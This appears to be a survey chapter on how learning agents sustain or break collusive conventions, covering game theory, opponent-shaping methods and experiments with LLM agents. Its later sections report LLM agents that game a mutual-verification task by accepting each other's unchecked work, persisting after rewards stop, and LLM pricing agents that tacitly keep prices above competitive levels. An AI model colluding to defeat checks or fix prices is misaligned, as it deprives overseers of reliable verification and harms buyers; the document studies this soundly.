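The tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, for a total of 9. A grim-trigger player would earn the same, since it also cooperates first and then defects. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing in any round, and its partner earns five times as much as before.

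The defector keeps defecting after the other agent is reformed, so it benefits from that agent's cooperation without cooperating in return.

If the owner later resumes training the agent for its own reward, the agent should return to defection even more readily than a pricing agent returns to the high price. A pricing agent has to learn that a profitable undercut leads to losses several rounds later. An agent that cooperates with a permanent defector earns 0 instead of 1 in the same round, so even a learner that ignores future rewards will register the loss.

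### How many cooperators are enough

A lone tit-for-tat player loses only 1 point by meeting a defector, but would gain 20 points by meeting another tit-for-tat player. In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used this imbalance to explain how cooperation could start among defectors. The first cooperators can be rare as long as they meet one another often enough.

Let s be the share of a newcomer's games that it plays against its own kind. Its average total is

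30s + 9(1 − s) = 9 + 21s

If newcomers are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet one, defectors earn 10. The newcomers earn more when 9 + 21s > 10, so s must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The share the newcomers need depends on how long games last. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the same steps give s > (1 − w)/(3 − w). When games last 100 rounds on average, 0.5% is enough. When they average only three, the newcomers need 14%, because they have fewer later rounds to make up the first-round loss.

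Owners can't always arrange for their agents to meet one another. Suppose 21 agents each play one game with every other agent, and two of them switch to tit-for-tat. Each of the two plays one game with the other and 19 with defectors, and averages 10.05 per game. The defectors average 10.4, because each exploits both tit-for-tat agents once. An owner who compared the two agents with their neighbours would think the switch had failed, although both score slightly more than before. If three agents switch, they average 11.1 and the defectors 10.6.

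Reciprocity is essential to the cooperators' success. Unconditional cooperators would need to play a third of their games with one another to beat defectors that rarely meet them. If everyone meets everyone, unconditional cooperators can never catch up, because as they become more common, the defectors' earnings from exploiting them rise faster than their own earnings from cooperating.

The calculation is of little use to an owner whose agent has only one partner, because the share s is then either zero or one, and the partner's owner decides which.

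### When a switch only breaks the match

Under some harmful conventions, no one can exploit an agent that leaves. Suppose ten agents exchange data in an old format. An exchange is worth 1 to each side in the old format, 2 in a new format, and nothing if the two agents use different formats. This is a pure coordination game, in which an agent gains only by matching its partner.

An agent that switches alone earns 0 instead of 1. Its partners lose too, because each of them now has one failed exchange in nine. In general, let a be the value of matching in the old convention, b the value of matching in the new one, and x the share of others that have already switched. Switching pays when

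x × b > (1 − x) × a, or x > a/(a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 2, an agent earns more by switching only if more than a third of the others have already switched. For one of the ten agents, that means at least four of the other nine, because with only three it would earn the same either way.

Once four agents have switched, they average 0.67 per exchange and the remaining six average 0.56, so everyone earns less than under the old convention. A fifth agent that switches earns 0.89, and from there the incentives favour the new format. If the new format were no better than the old one, half the agents would have to switch before the incentives favoured it.

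The stag hunt described earlier also has a threshold of one half, but for a different reason. A hunter who keeps hunting hare still earns 1 when others switch to stag, so hare remains safe however many switch.

The first round after one agent leaves looks different in each kind of convention:

| Convention | Agent that leaves | Its partner | Partner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices, one seller cuts from 1.925 to 1.473 | 0.337 → 0.368 | 0.337 → 0.118 | Cuts its price, if it punishes |
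| Mutual defection | 1 → 0 | 1 → 5 | Keeps defecting |
| Old data format | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | Keeps the old format |

In the last two rows, the owners could reach a better outcome even with partners whose policies are fixed, if enough owners moved at once. But no owner can profit by moving first alone.

### Learning agents that end up defecting

The prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single move, but real agents have to learn a whole course of behavior. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas, a class of games in which cooperation and defection are policies carried out over many steps. To identify such a game, the researchers match cooperative and defecting policies with each other and average the results. Mutual cooperation must earn more than mutual defection, more than being exploited,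 and more than taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be a temptation to defect, either from greed (exploiting a cooperator earns the most) or from fear (cooperating alone earns less than mutual defection).

In one of their games, Gathering, two agents collect apples that regrow. Each can fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Two deep Q-networks, neural-network versions of the Q-learning agents described earlier, trained together for 40 million steps, each treating the other as part of its environment.

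The players became aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and stayed more peaceful when apples were plentiful. Two aggressive players typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one lost because it never had that time.

Agents that cared more about future reward defected more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, patience helps to sustain cooperation.

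Results are more uniform in a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a version in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Each agent followed the exact gradient of its own long-run reward, the direction of change that raises the reward fastest. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged −1.98 per round.

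Ordinary reinforcement learning can wear away a language model's tendency to cooperate, even though the model was trained on a great deal of text about fairness and cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train several open models on three dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B. In all three, rewards fell to the level agents get when they all act greedily. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning effort, which cooperated too much and so was in the position of the lone cooperator.

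Two further studies had similar results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models separately, each for its own reward, and both models ended up defecting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents also ended up defecting when they trained only against each other. All these results concern training from a common start, so they show where independent learning leads. A reformed agent whose training continues faces the same pressure to defect.

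### What training does to a cooperator among defectors

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a model in which this pressure has an exact form. A player that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Two probabilities describe each player. Its reciprocity p is the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness q is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p near 1 and q near 0. Both probabilities stay between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate.

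Each extra unit of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by c. It also raises the partner's cooperation by r, the partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness, which adds b × r to the player's payoff. Cooperating more therefore benefits the player only if r is greater than c/b. A permanent defector has r = 0, so cooperating with it only lowers the player's payoff.

Among permanent defectors, the gradient is −cε for reciprocity and −c(1 − ε) for forgiveness. With Wolfe and Plotkin's values (c = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.2), one update lowers forgiveness by about 0.1 and reciprocity by only 0.0001. Reciprocity falls less because defectors almost never cooperate, so the agent rarely uses the part of its policy that responds to cooperation.

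Suppose a reformed agent starts with its probabilities of reciprocity and forgiveness both at 0.9. After nine updates its forgiveness is gone, but its reciprocity has barely changed, so it now plays much like tit-for-tat. Losing the reciprocity as well would take roughly another 9,000 updates. During that time the agent looks like a defector because no partner cooperates with it, but it would still respond to one that began to cooperate.

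Whether this leftover reciprocity can restore cooperation depends on how fast the other agents learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another and all updated at once. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When learning rates varied widely, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners kept their reciprocity while the other agents became much less forgiving, and there were enough slow learners to make cooperation advantageous again.

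That is encouraging for large populations, but with ten agents, at most a moderate share of runs reached cooperation over much of the range tested. Random noise in the updates also helped a large population reach cooperation, while an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. An owner whose agent faces a single rival can't count on either effect.

### Learning that allows for the partner's learning

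An ordinary learner changes its policy in the way that would earn more if its partner's policy stayed the same. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), instead looks for the change that would earn more after the partner has made its own next update. Steering another agent's learning in this way is called opponent shaping.

Write V_A and V_B for the long-run rewards of agents A and B, δ and η for the size of their learning steps, and ∇_A and ∇_B for the rates of change with respect to each agent's policy. LOLA assumes that B will take an ordinary step, η × ∇_B V_B. Agent A then updates its policy by

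δ × ∇_A V_A + δη × (∇_B V_A)ᵀ × ∇_A∇_B V_B

The first term is the ordinary update. The second term is new. It multiplies ∇_B V_A, which measures how A's reward would change if B's policy changed, by ∇_A∇_B V_B. This second factor measures how a change in A's policy would alter the direction in which B learns. The product moves A towards policies that teach B to do what benefits A.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, an agent that accounts for how its partner learns can benefit from reciprocity. If cooperation has a benefit b = 1 to the recipient and a cost c = 0.5 to the cooperator, agent B gains by cooperating more only if agent A's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than 0.5. If the difference is 0.4, B learns to defect. If A raises the difference to 0.6, B learns to cooperate, and A gains more from B's cooperation than it loses by cooperating more itself. An ordinary learner overlooks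 this gain because it treats B's policy as fixed.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, LOLA changed the results as follows:

| Pair | First agent, per round | Second agent, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The middle row is a counterexample to the claim that a lone cooperator loses. Only one agent changed how it learned, but both it and its partner earned more than under mutual defection. The agent that changed gained more than its partner, so its owner would have had a selfish reason to make the change.

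Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the play between LOLA learners as tit-for-tat. They also classed 21% of the play between ordinary learners that way, though those learners earned almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection, so the rewards are a better guide than these percentages. LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where an agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. Pairs of LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% if they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour.

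The inference matters because the basic method needs B's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule, which is more than a competitor would normally know. The assumed learning rule may also be wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA treats its partner as an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA, so each ignores the other's attempt to steer it.

### Newer ways to shape a partner

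LOLA is also impractical for large models because, as Piche and colleagues note, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead trained language models with Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation. This method relies on advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's policy would on average. It in effect builds reciprocity into training by reinforcing actions that help agent B if agent A has recently done well, and actions that hurt B if A has done badly.

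Training requires the advantages of both agents, but using the finished model does not. When Piche and colleagues froze one such model and let an ordinary learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This is probably the most practical result for an owner, since only the partner has to learn further, not the reformed agent.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained an agent, called a shaper, to influence how its partner learned without access to the partner's internals. The shaper played five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each against a partner that updated after every episode. The shaper updated only after all five and received a running count of past outcomes, so its reward reflected how its play had affected the partner's learning. It exploited partners in the prisoner's dilemma and improved coordination in the stag hunt. The models had only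 two billion parameters, and each action was a single word or letter.

Shaping can end mutual defection but leave the shaper exploiting its partner's cooperation. Lee and colleagues tested a shaper in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. A neural network learned, by trial and error, a rule for updating the shaper's policy after every match of 20 rounds, using only what the shaper had seen. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in only 16.4%. If the two chose independently, the shaper would have earned about 4.4 per round and its partner about 0.6, less than the partner would have got by always defecting.

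Two copies of the same shaper, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Weis and colleagues describe a similar route from exploitation to cooperation. They first trained an agent against many random strategies, which taught it to infer its partner's strategy during play and adapt to it. A second agent then learned to extort the first. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. In this account, a lone shaper tends to exploit its partner, and cooperation develops when shapers meet each other.

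### Why the partner has to be learning

LOLA's extra term contains η, the size of the partner's learning step. If the partner's policy is frozen, η is zero and the term disappears, which leaves the ordinary update. Against permanent defectors, that update leads back to defection. A more sophisticated method can't avoid this, because no agent can earn more than 10 from a partner that always defects.

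Lee and colleagues froze the shaper instead, replaying each run with its final policy in place from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, compared with 92.9% by the end of the runs in which the shaper kept adapting. The sequence of changes in the shaper's policy had steered the learner toward cooperation. The frozen model in Piche and colleagues' experiment didn't need such changes because its fixed policy already rewarded cooperation. In both cases, the partner had to be learning.

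An agent can learn without changing its weights. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent's weights, but it still adjusted its play to what happened within an episode, and the other agent could exploit that. So an owner who knows only that a rival's model is frozen doesn't know whether shaping that rival can work.

A partner that learns from its own experience, like the pricing agents whose exploration had faded, also has to try cooperating now and then. If it always defects, it won't find out what cooperation would earn, even if the reformed agent would reward cooperation in every round. The agents in the exact-gradient experiments could calculate those earnings without testing cooperation.

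## Do language-model agents resume colluding after one of them is replaced?

A Q-learning agent keeps everything it has learned in one table, so resetting the table erases both its habits and its experience. In a language-model agent, training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. The weights usually stay fixed during use, and the agent adapts through its context, the text it receives each time it acts. This text can include instructions, a record of earlier rounds and the agent's own notes.

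In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing agents a memory of this kind. In each round, the model received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, market data from up to 100 previous rounds, and the plans and insights it had written the round before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The model retained nothing between rounds, so anything it had learned about its rival had to be in that text.

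The owner of such an agent can change it in several ways:

- **Rewriting its instructions** leaves its memory and weights as they were.
- **Wiping its memory** leaves the same model with no record of the convention.
- **Installing another model** changes the weights, but the new model may continue the old pattern if it inherits the old notes.
- **Retraining the weights** may also leave the notes in place.

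The experiments below change instructions, memories and models. None retrains a language model's weights, so they are evidence about replacing an agent rather than retraining one.

### A rule that two agents learn to ignore

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, replaced agents after they had started to collude. The task comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents, Alice and Bob, check each other's work over a series of episodes, which all follow the same steps:

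1. Each agent tests a different Python function against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's answer.
4. Each agent learns its reward and writes private notes for later episodes.

An agent may accept an answer only after seeing the complete log of its partner's work. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit into the messages, so an agent that follows this rule has to reject every answer. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept anyway. Shi and colleagues had found such behavior in 94% of runs across ten models.

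The reward encourages agents to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's answer is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own answer is right. If both answers are correct, the payoffs are:

| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 20 each | 10 each |
| Alice rejects | 10 each | 0 each |

Alice earns 10 points more by accepting, whatever Bob does, and neither agent needs the other's cooperation to profit from breaking the rule. A high price, by contrast, is profitable only if the rival's price is high too. This pattern of accepting still counts as a collusive convention, because both agents gain while anyone who relies on the checks loses the protection they provide.

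Cahyono let pairs play for reward until both agents had accepted in the same episode twice, then saved their history. This produced 15 histories for each of three models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cahyono then resumed the same 45 histories under different conditions, so every comparison started from the same past. Most of the 1,325 runs lasted five further episodes. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded.

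### Replacing one agent

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory but kept its name and, in the main tests, its model. Its partner kept a full record of the earlier episodes.

When the reward stopped at the same time as the replacement, the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The pair stopped colluding only because the newcomer followed the rule.

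The newcomer had some influence, as GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with it than with their old partners, with whom they had accepted 88% and 100% of the time, respectively. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new did not change their acceptance rate, which stayed at 73% of verdicts. They did not mention the replacement in any of their 146 written explanations.

When the reward continued, every newcomer rejected at first, but many soon learned to accept. The table shows how often both agents accepted over the next five episodes and how many runs re-formed the convention. A run counts as re-forming it if both agents accepted together in at least two episodes.

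| Model | Both accept: nobody replaced | Both accept: one replaced | Both accept: both replaced | Re-formed: one replaced | Re-formed: both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 78% | 33% | 12% | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 79% | 79% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 97% | 49% | 16% | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, replacing one agent cut collusion by about half or more over these five episodes, and replacing both cut it much further. For DeepSeek, replacing both had the same effect as replacing one, because new pairs learned to collude almost immediately. Collusion would probably return more often over a longer run than it did in these five episodes.

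The remaining agent sped up the return to collusion mainly because it was already accepting, so only the newcomer had to change. There is less evidence that the remaining agent taught the newcomer to collude. Gemini newcomers accepted in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for agents in pairs where both were new. With GPT-6-Luna, the difference was small and inconsistent, and with DeepSeek there was none.

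Cahyono contrasts these results with those for Q-learning agents, whose high prices collapse when they meet a new partner. In this account, the language-model agent has learned that a summary is good enough evidence, whoever the partner is. But the difference may come from the task. While the reward lasts, accepting is profitable with any partner, so a Q-learning agent might also keep accepting. However, the payoffs cannot explain why the language-model agents kept accepting after the reward ended.

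### A newcomer that runs on another model

An owner might hope to prevent collusion by switching to another company's model. Cahyono tested this with the reward still running. Collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new and ran on the same two models. The numbers below are out of 15:

| Remaining agent | Newcomer | Re-formed | Re-formed when both were new |
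|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 | 12 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 | 9 |

Replacing an agent with a different model made collusion return less often in one case and more often in another. When the remaining agent was Gemini, collusion returned in 7 of 15 runs with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer, compared with 13 of 15 with another Gemini. When the remaining agent was GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, compared with half of the runs with another GPT-6-Luna.

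The newcomer's model also affected the agent that stayed. GPT-6-Luna agents that stayed accepted in 75% of their verdicts when the newcomer was also GPT-6-Luna, but in only 36% when it was Gemini.

### Memory as the carrier

Collusion often continued after the reward ended, which suggests that the incentive alone did not sustain it. In pairs where neither agent was replaced, both agents still accepted in 78% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna and in all episodes with DeepSeek and Gemini. With a notice that the reward had ended, the rates were 56% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 97% for Gemini. One Gemini agent wrote "with no rewards, I'm torn" and then accepted.

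Wiping both agents' memories when the reward ended stopped collusion completely. Removing only part of the memory was often not enough:

| Removed when the reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for earlier verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Earlier messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
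| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Different models therefore stored the convention in different parts of their memory. The location could also depend on how collusion had begun. Some Gemini pairs had made an explicit agreement, as when one agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Without their earlier messages, these pairs still colluded in 96% of episodes, perhaps because other parts of their memory repeated the agreement. Gemini pairs that had relaxed the rule without an agreement colluded in only 22% of episodes when their earlier messages were missing.

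A smaller test, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, limited how far back the agents could remember once the reward had ended:

| Memory | Both accept, episodes 1–5 | Both accept, episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Last five episodes | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Last two episodes | 0 of 25 | not tested |

With the five-episode limit, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though some runs had continued to collude without a reward. Recent examples of mutual acceptance were not enough to sustain the convention. The agents seem to have needed examples in memory of being rewarded for accepting. If the reward had continued, new rewarded episodes would have kept entering their memory.

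Cahyono also cut some histories before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents still accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating their past actions.

The agents also didn't seem loyal to their partners. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log. Answering no would take 10 points from the partner, but all 60 replies to the auditor were truthful. In the same episodes, the agents had accepted 50 of 60 answers without the log because they had come to treat a summary as sufficient.

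### Penalties and a longer channel

Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points each time an agent accepted without the complete log. When the agents weren't told why their reward was lower, the share of episodes in which both accepted was 66% with GPT-6-Luna (83% without the penalty), 100% with DeepSeek (also 100% without it) and 98% with Gemini (100% without it).

This is a weak test of penalties because the deduction only cancels the 10 points an agent earns for correctly accepting an answer. An agent that accepts ends up no worse off than one that rejects, and its partner still gains 10 points. A larger penalty might have worked better.

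Adding an audit message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. Once Alice could read the log, the verdict that followed the rule also earned the reward. Price cartels have no obvious equivalent fix, because high prices are profitable even when every rule is easy to follow.

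The main results all come from one kind of task and from pairs that colluded within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer to collude might have stopped more readily. The agents also kept full transcripts, and agents that store only summaries might behave differently.

Cahyono repeated most of the tests on database searches, using five GPT-6-Luna histories. After a replacement without reward, the remaining agent accepted in 25 of 50 verdicts and the newcomer in none. However, announcing the end of the reward reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. When the reward continued, collusion re-formed in 3 of 10 runs after one agent was replaced and in 1 of 5 after both were.

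### Replacing a pricing agent

Cahyono also tested replacing sellers in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, using GPT-6-Luna and a prompt from Fish and colleagues. Five pairs of sellers played 30 rounds each, and three pairs' prices reached the range that Cahyono counted as collusive, from about 1.70 to 2.31. Each of these three pairs then continued for ten rounds under each of three conditions, for a total of 30 rounds per condition. Both prices were in the collusive range in all 30 rounds when both sellers stayed, in 9 when one was replaced, and in 1 when both were replaced.

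Replacing an agent raised prices rather than making them competitive. The new sellers opened close to the highest price mentioned in their instructions, well above the monopoly price of about 1.93. Cahyono did not treat this as a usable test, because new agents have to start near the competitive price for anyone to tell whether they have been drawn into collusion. Ten rounds were also too few to show where prices would settle.

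In a second pilot, five buyers and five sellers traded in an auction. Sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before. Only one of the five sessions had been trading well above the competitive price, so the pilot provides little evidence about collusion. But it suggests that a convention can survive even if every agent in it loses its memory, as long as the old prices remain public. An owner who replaces a pricing agent might also have to keep the new one from reading the market's price history.

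### Fear of a price war

Language-model agents may keep prices high because they expect a price cut to start a price war, whether or not their rivals would respond that way. Fish and colleagues tested this by editing the agents' notes.

Pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the goal of long-run profit and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the one-shot Nash price, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. With the first version, the newer GPT-5.2 reached an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43.

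Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and the wording of 221 of these was closer to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and deleted its insights. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Replacing the plan with sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Deleting the insights cannot explain both changes, because they go in opposite directions.

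The effect was modest, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and the researchers measured only the next price. But a single sentence in memory changed the agent's behavior while its weights stayed the same.

It is less clear that a price cut would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous round. After its rival charged 0.10 less, an agent charged about 0.010 less under the first set of instructions and only 0.002 less under the second. They consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, but the punishment is very mild.

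Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and A permanently lowers its price to 1.70. The larger estimate, after accounting for B's tendency to stay near its own last price, implies that B's price would eventually fall by about 0.02, to 1.78. Under the demand formula, A's profit would then rise from 0.327 to 0.345 per round. An agent that never makes such a cut, to avoid retaliation, would not learn that it raises profit. However, the estimates describe ordinary play, and a sudden, deeper cut might provoke a stronger response.

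In another experiment, one agent received the first set of instructions and its rival received the second. Both still charged more than the Nash price. The agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. The rival charged less than it would have if both agents had received its instructions.

### Markets that were mixed from the start

Those two agents started the first round with different instructions. Such experiments show whether agents that differ reach high prices together, but not whether an established convention would survive the replacement of one agent. When one seller is replaced during play, the other remembers the old prices, and the newcomer may be able to look them up.

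Keppo and colleagues varied how patient the agents were by changing their instructions, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price. Telling one of the two to care only about current profit weakened the convention, but the average price was still 1.62, or 10% above the Nash price.

GPT-5-mini agents charged more than the monopoly price on average in both pairings. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price, and a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 2.00, which is 36% above it. By the demand formula, two sellers earn about 0.24 each at 2.31 and 0.33 each at 2.00. The short-sighted partner would therefore have helped the sellers as well as the buyers, by lowering the price towards the monopoly level, which maximises joint profit.

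Keppo and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to a replacement. They trained Q-learning agents in pairs, then paired one of them with a language model instead. They reported a price 2% above the Nash price when the Q-learning agent was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning. Prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the mixed pair reduced prices. For markets that did not settle, they use the lower of the two sellers' final prices, while the 22% for two patient language models uses the average price. The Q-learning agents may also never have formed a firm convention, because their exploration faded a thousand times as fast as in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, so each agent made about 250 random choices instead of 250,000.

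*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, each run by a low-cost model from one of four companies. The Nash price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT figure is negative mainly because prices in most runs drifted far above the monopoly level, not because the sellers competed.

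| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average of the same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing models by itself did not clearly reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for individual pairings are also uncertain. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the market with all four models differed significantly from its benchmark, and only on one of two statistical tests.

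Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models rarely changed them, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. An agent that joins an established market may behave differently because it can see what the others have been charging.

Gemini kept prices up but profited less from doing so than DeepSeek or Claude. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek earned 0.87 on the profit-gain scale and Gemini 0.59. In Lee's pairwise comparisons, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude more than Gemini. GPT earned less than all three, but its own markets never settled on a collusive price.

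DeepSeek could keep this advantage because its rivals rarely retaliated. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. An agent that started charging slightly less in such a market would probably earn more, but its rivals would mostly keep their prices high. Lee counted undercuts of as little as one cent, so a much deeper cut might have a different effect.

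## When can one agent change the outcome alone?

An agent that keeps undercutting, whatever its rivals do, can lower prices on its own. In the two-seller market, an agent that always charged the one-shot Nash price ended a grim-trigger convention but lost about a third of its profit. In larger markets, one such agent can be enough, whatever punishment its rivals use.

### One defector among many sellers

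*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market in which N sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to produce. In each round, every seller sets a price from 0 to 1. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers that tie for the lowest price share them. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The sellers start with AI agents whose policies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, and this equilibrium may keep the price as high as 1.

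One seller, the defector, then switches to a no-regret strategy while the other agents' policies stay frozen. Regret is the difference between what a strategy earned and what the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. A no-regret strategy brings the average regret per round towards zero. Collina and colleagues imagine a person taking over the pricing by hand, but software can follow such a strategy too.

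Suppose the sellers had been sharing the monopoly profit equally, so the defector earned 1/N per round. Three steps lead to a limit on the new price:

1. The old convention was an equilibrium, so the defector cannot earn more than 1/N with any new strategy.
2. If the defector had charged a fixed price p throughout, it would have won every round in which all its rivals charged more than p. Write F(p) for the share of such rounds. The fixed price would have earned p × F(p), and a no-regret strategy earns at least about as much. So p × F(p) is at most 1/N, and F(p) is at most 1/(Np).
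3. The average of the rivals' lowest price equals the area under F(p) between 0 and 1. Up to p = 1/N, F(p) is at most 1, which contributes 1/N to the area. Beyond that point, the area under 1/(Np) is (ln N)/N.

Buyers therefore pay at most (ln N + 1)/N on average. With ten sellers, for example, the rivals' lowest price can exceed 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds. If it exceeded 0.5 more often, the defector could earn more than 0.1 by charging 0.5, and the old convention would not have been an equilibrium.

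If profits were unequal, a defector in the lower half could have earned more than 1/N. With ten sellers it could have earned up to one-sixth of the total, because at least five others earned as much or more. The same steps then give a higher limit:

| Number of sellers | Highest average price if the defector had an equal share | Highest average price if it earned the most a lower-half seller can |
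|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

One defector thus makes a large difference in a market with many sellers, but the result promises little to the customers of two.

The defector's loss depends on how its rivals punish. If they drop to a price of 0 permanently, the defector earns nothing. If they drop to 1/N, it can charge slightly less, serve the whole market and earn about as much as before.

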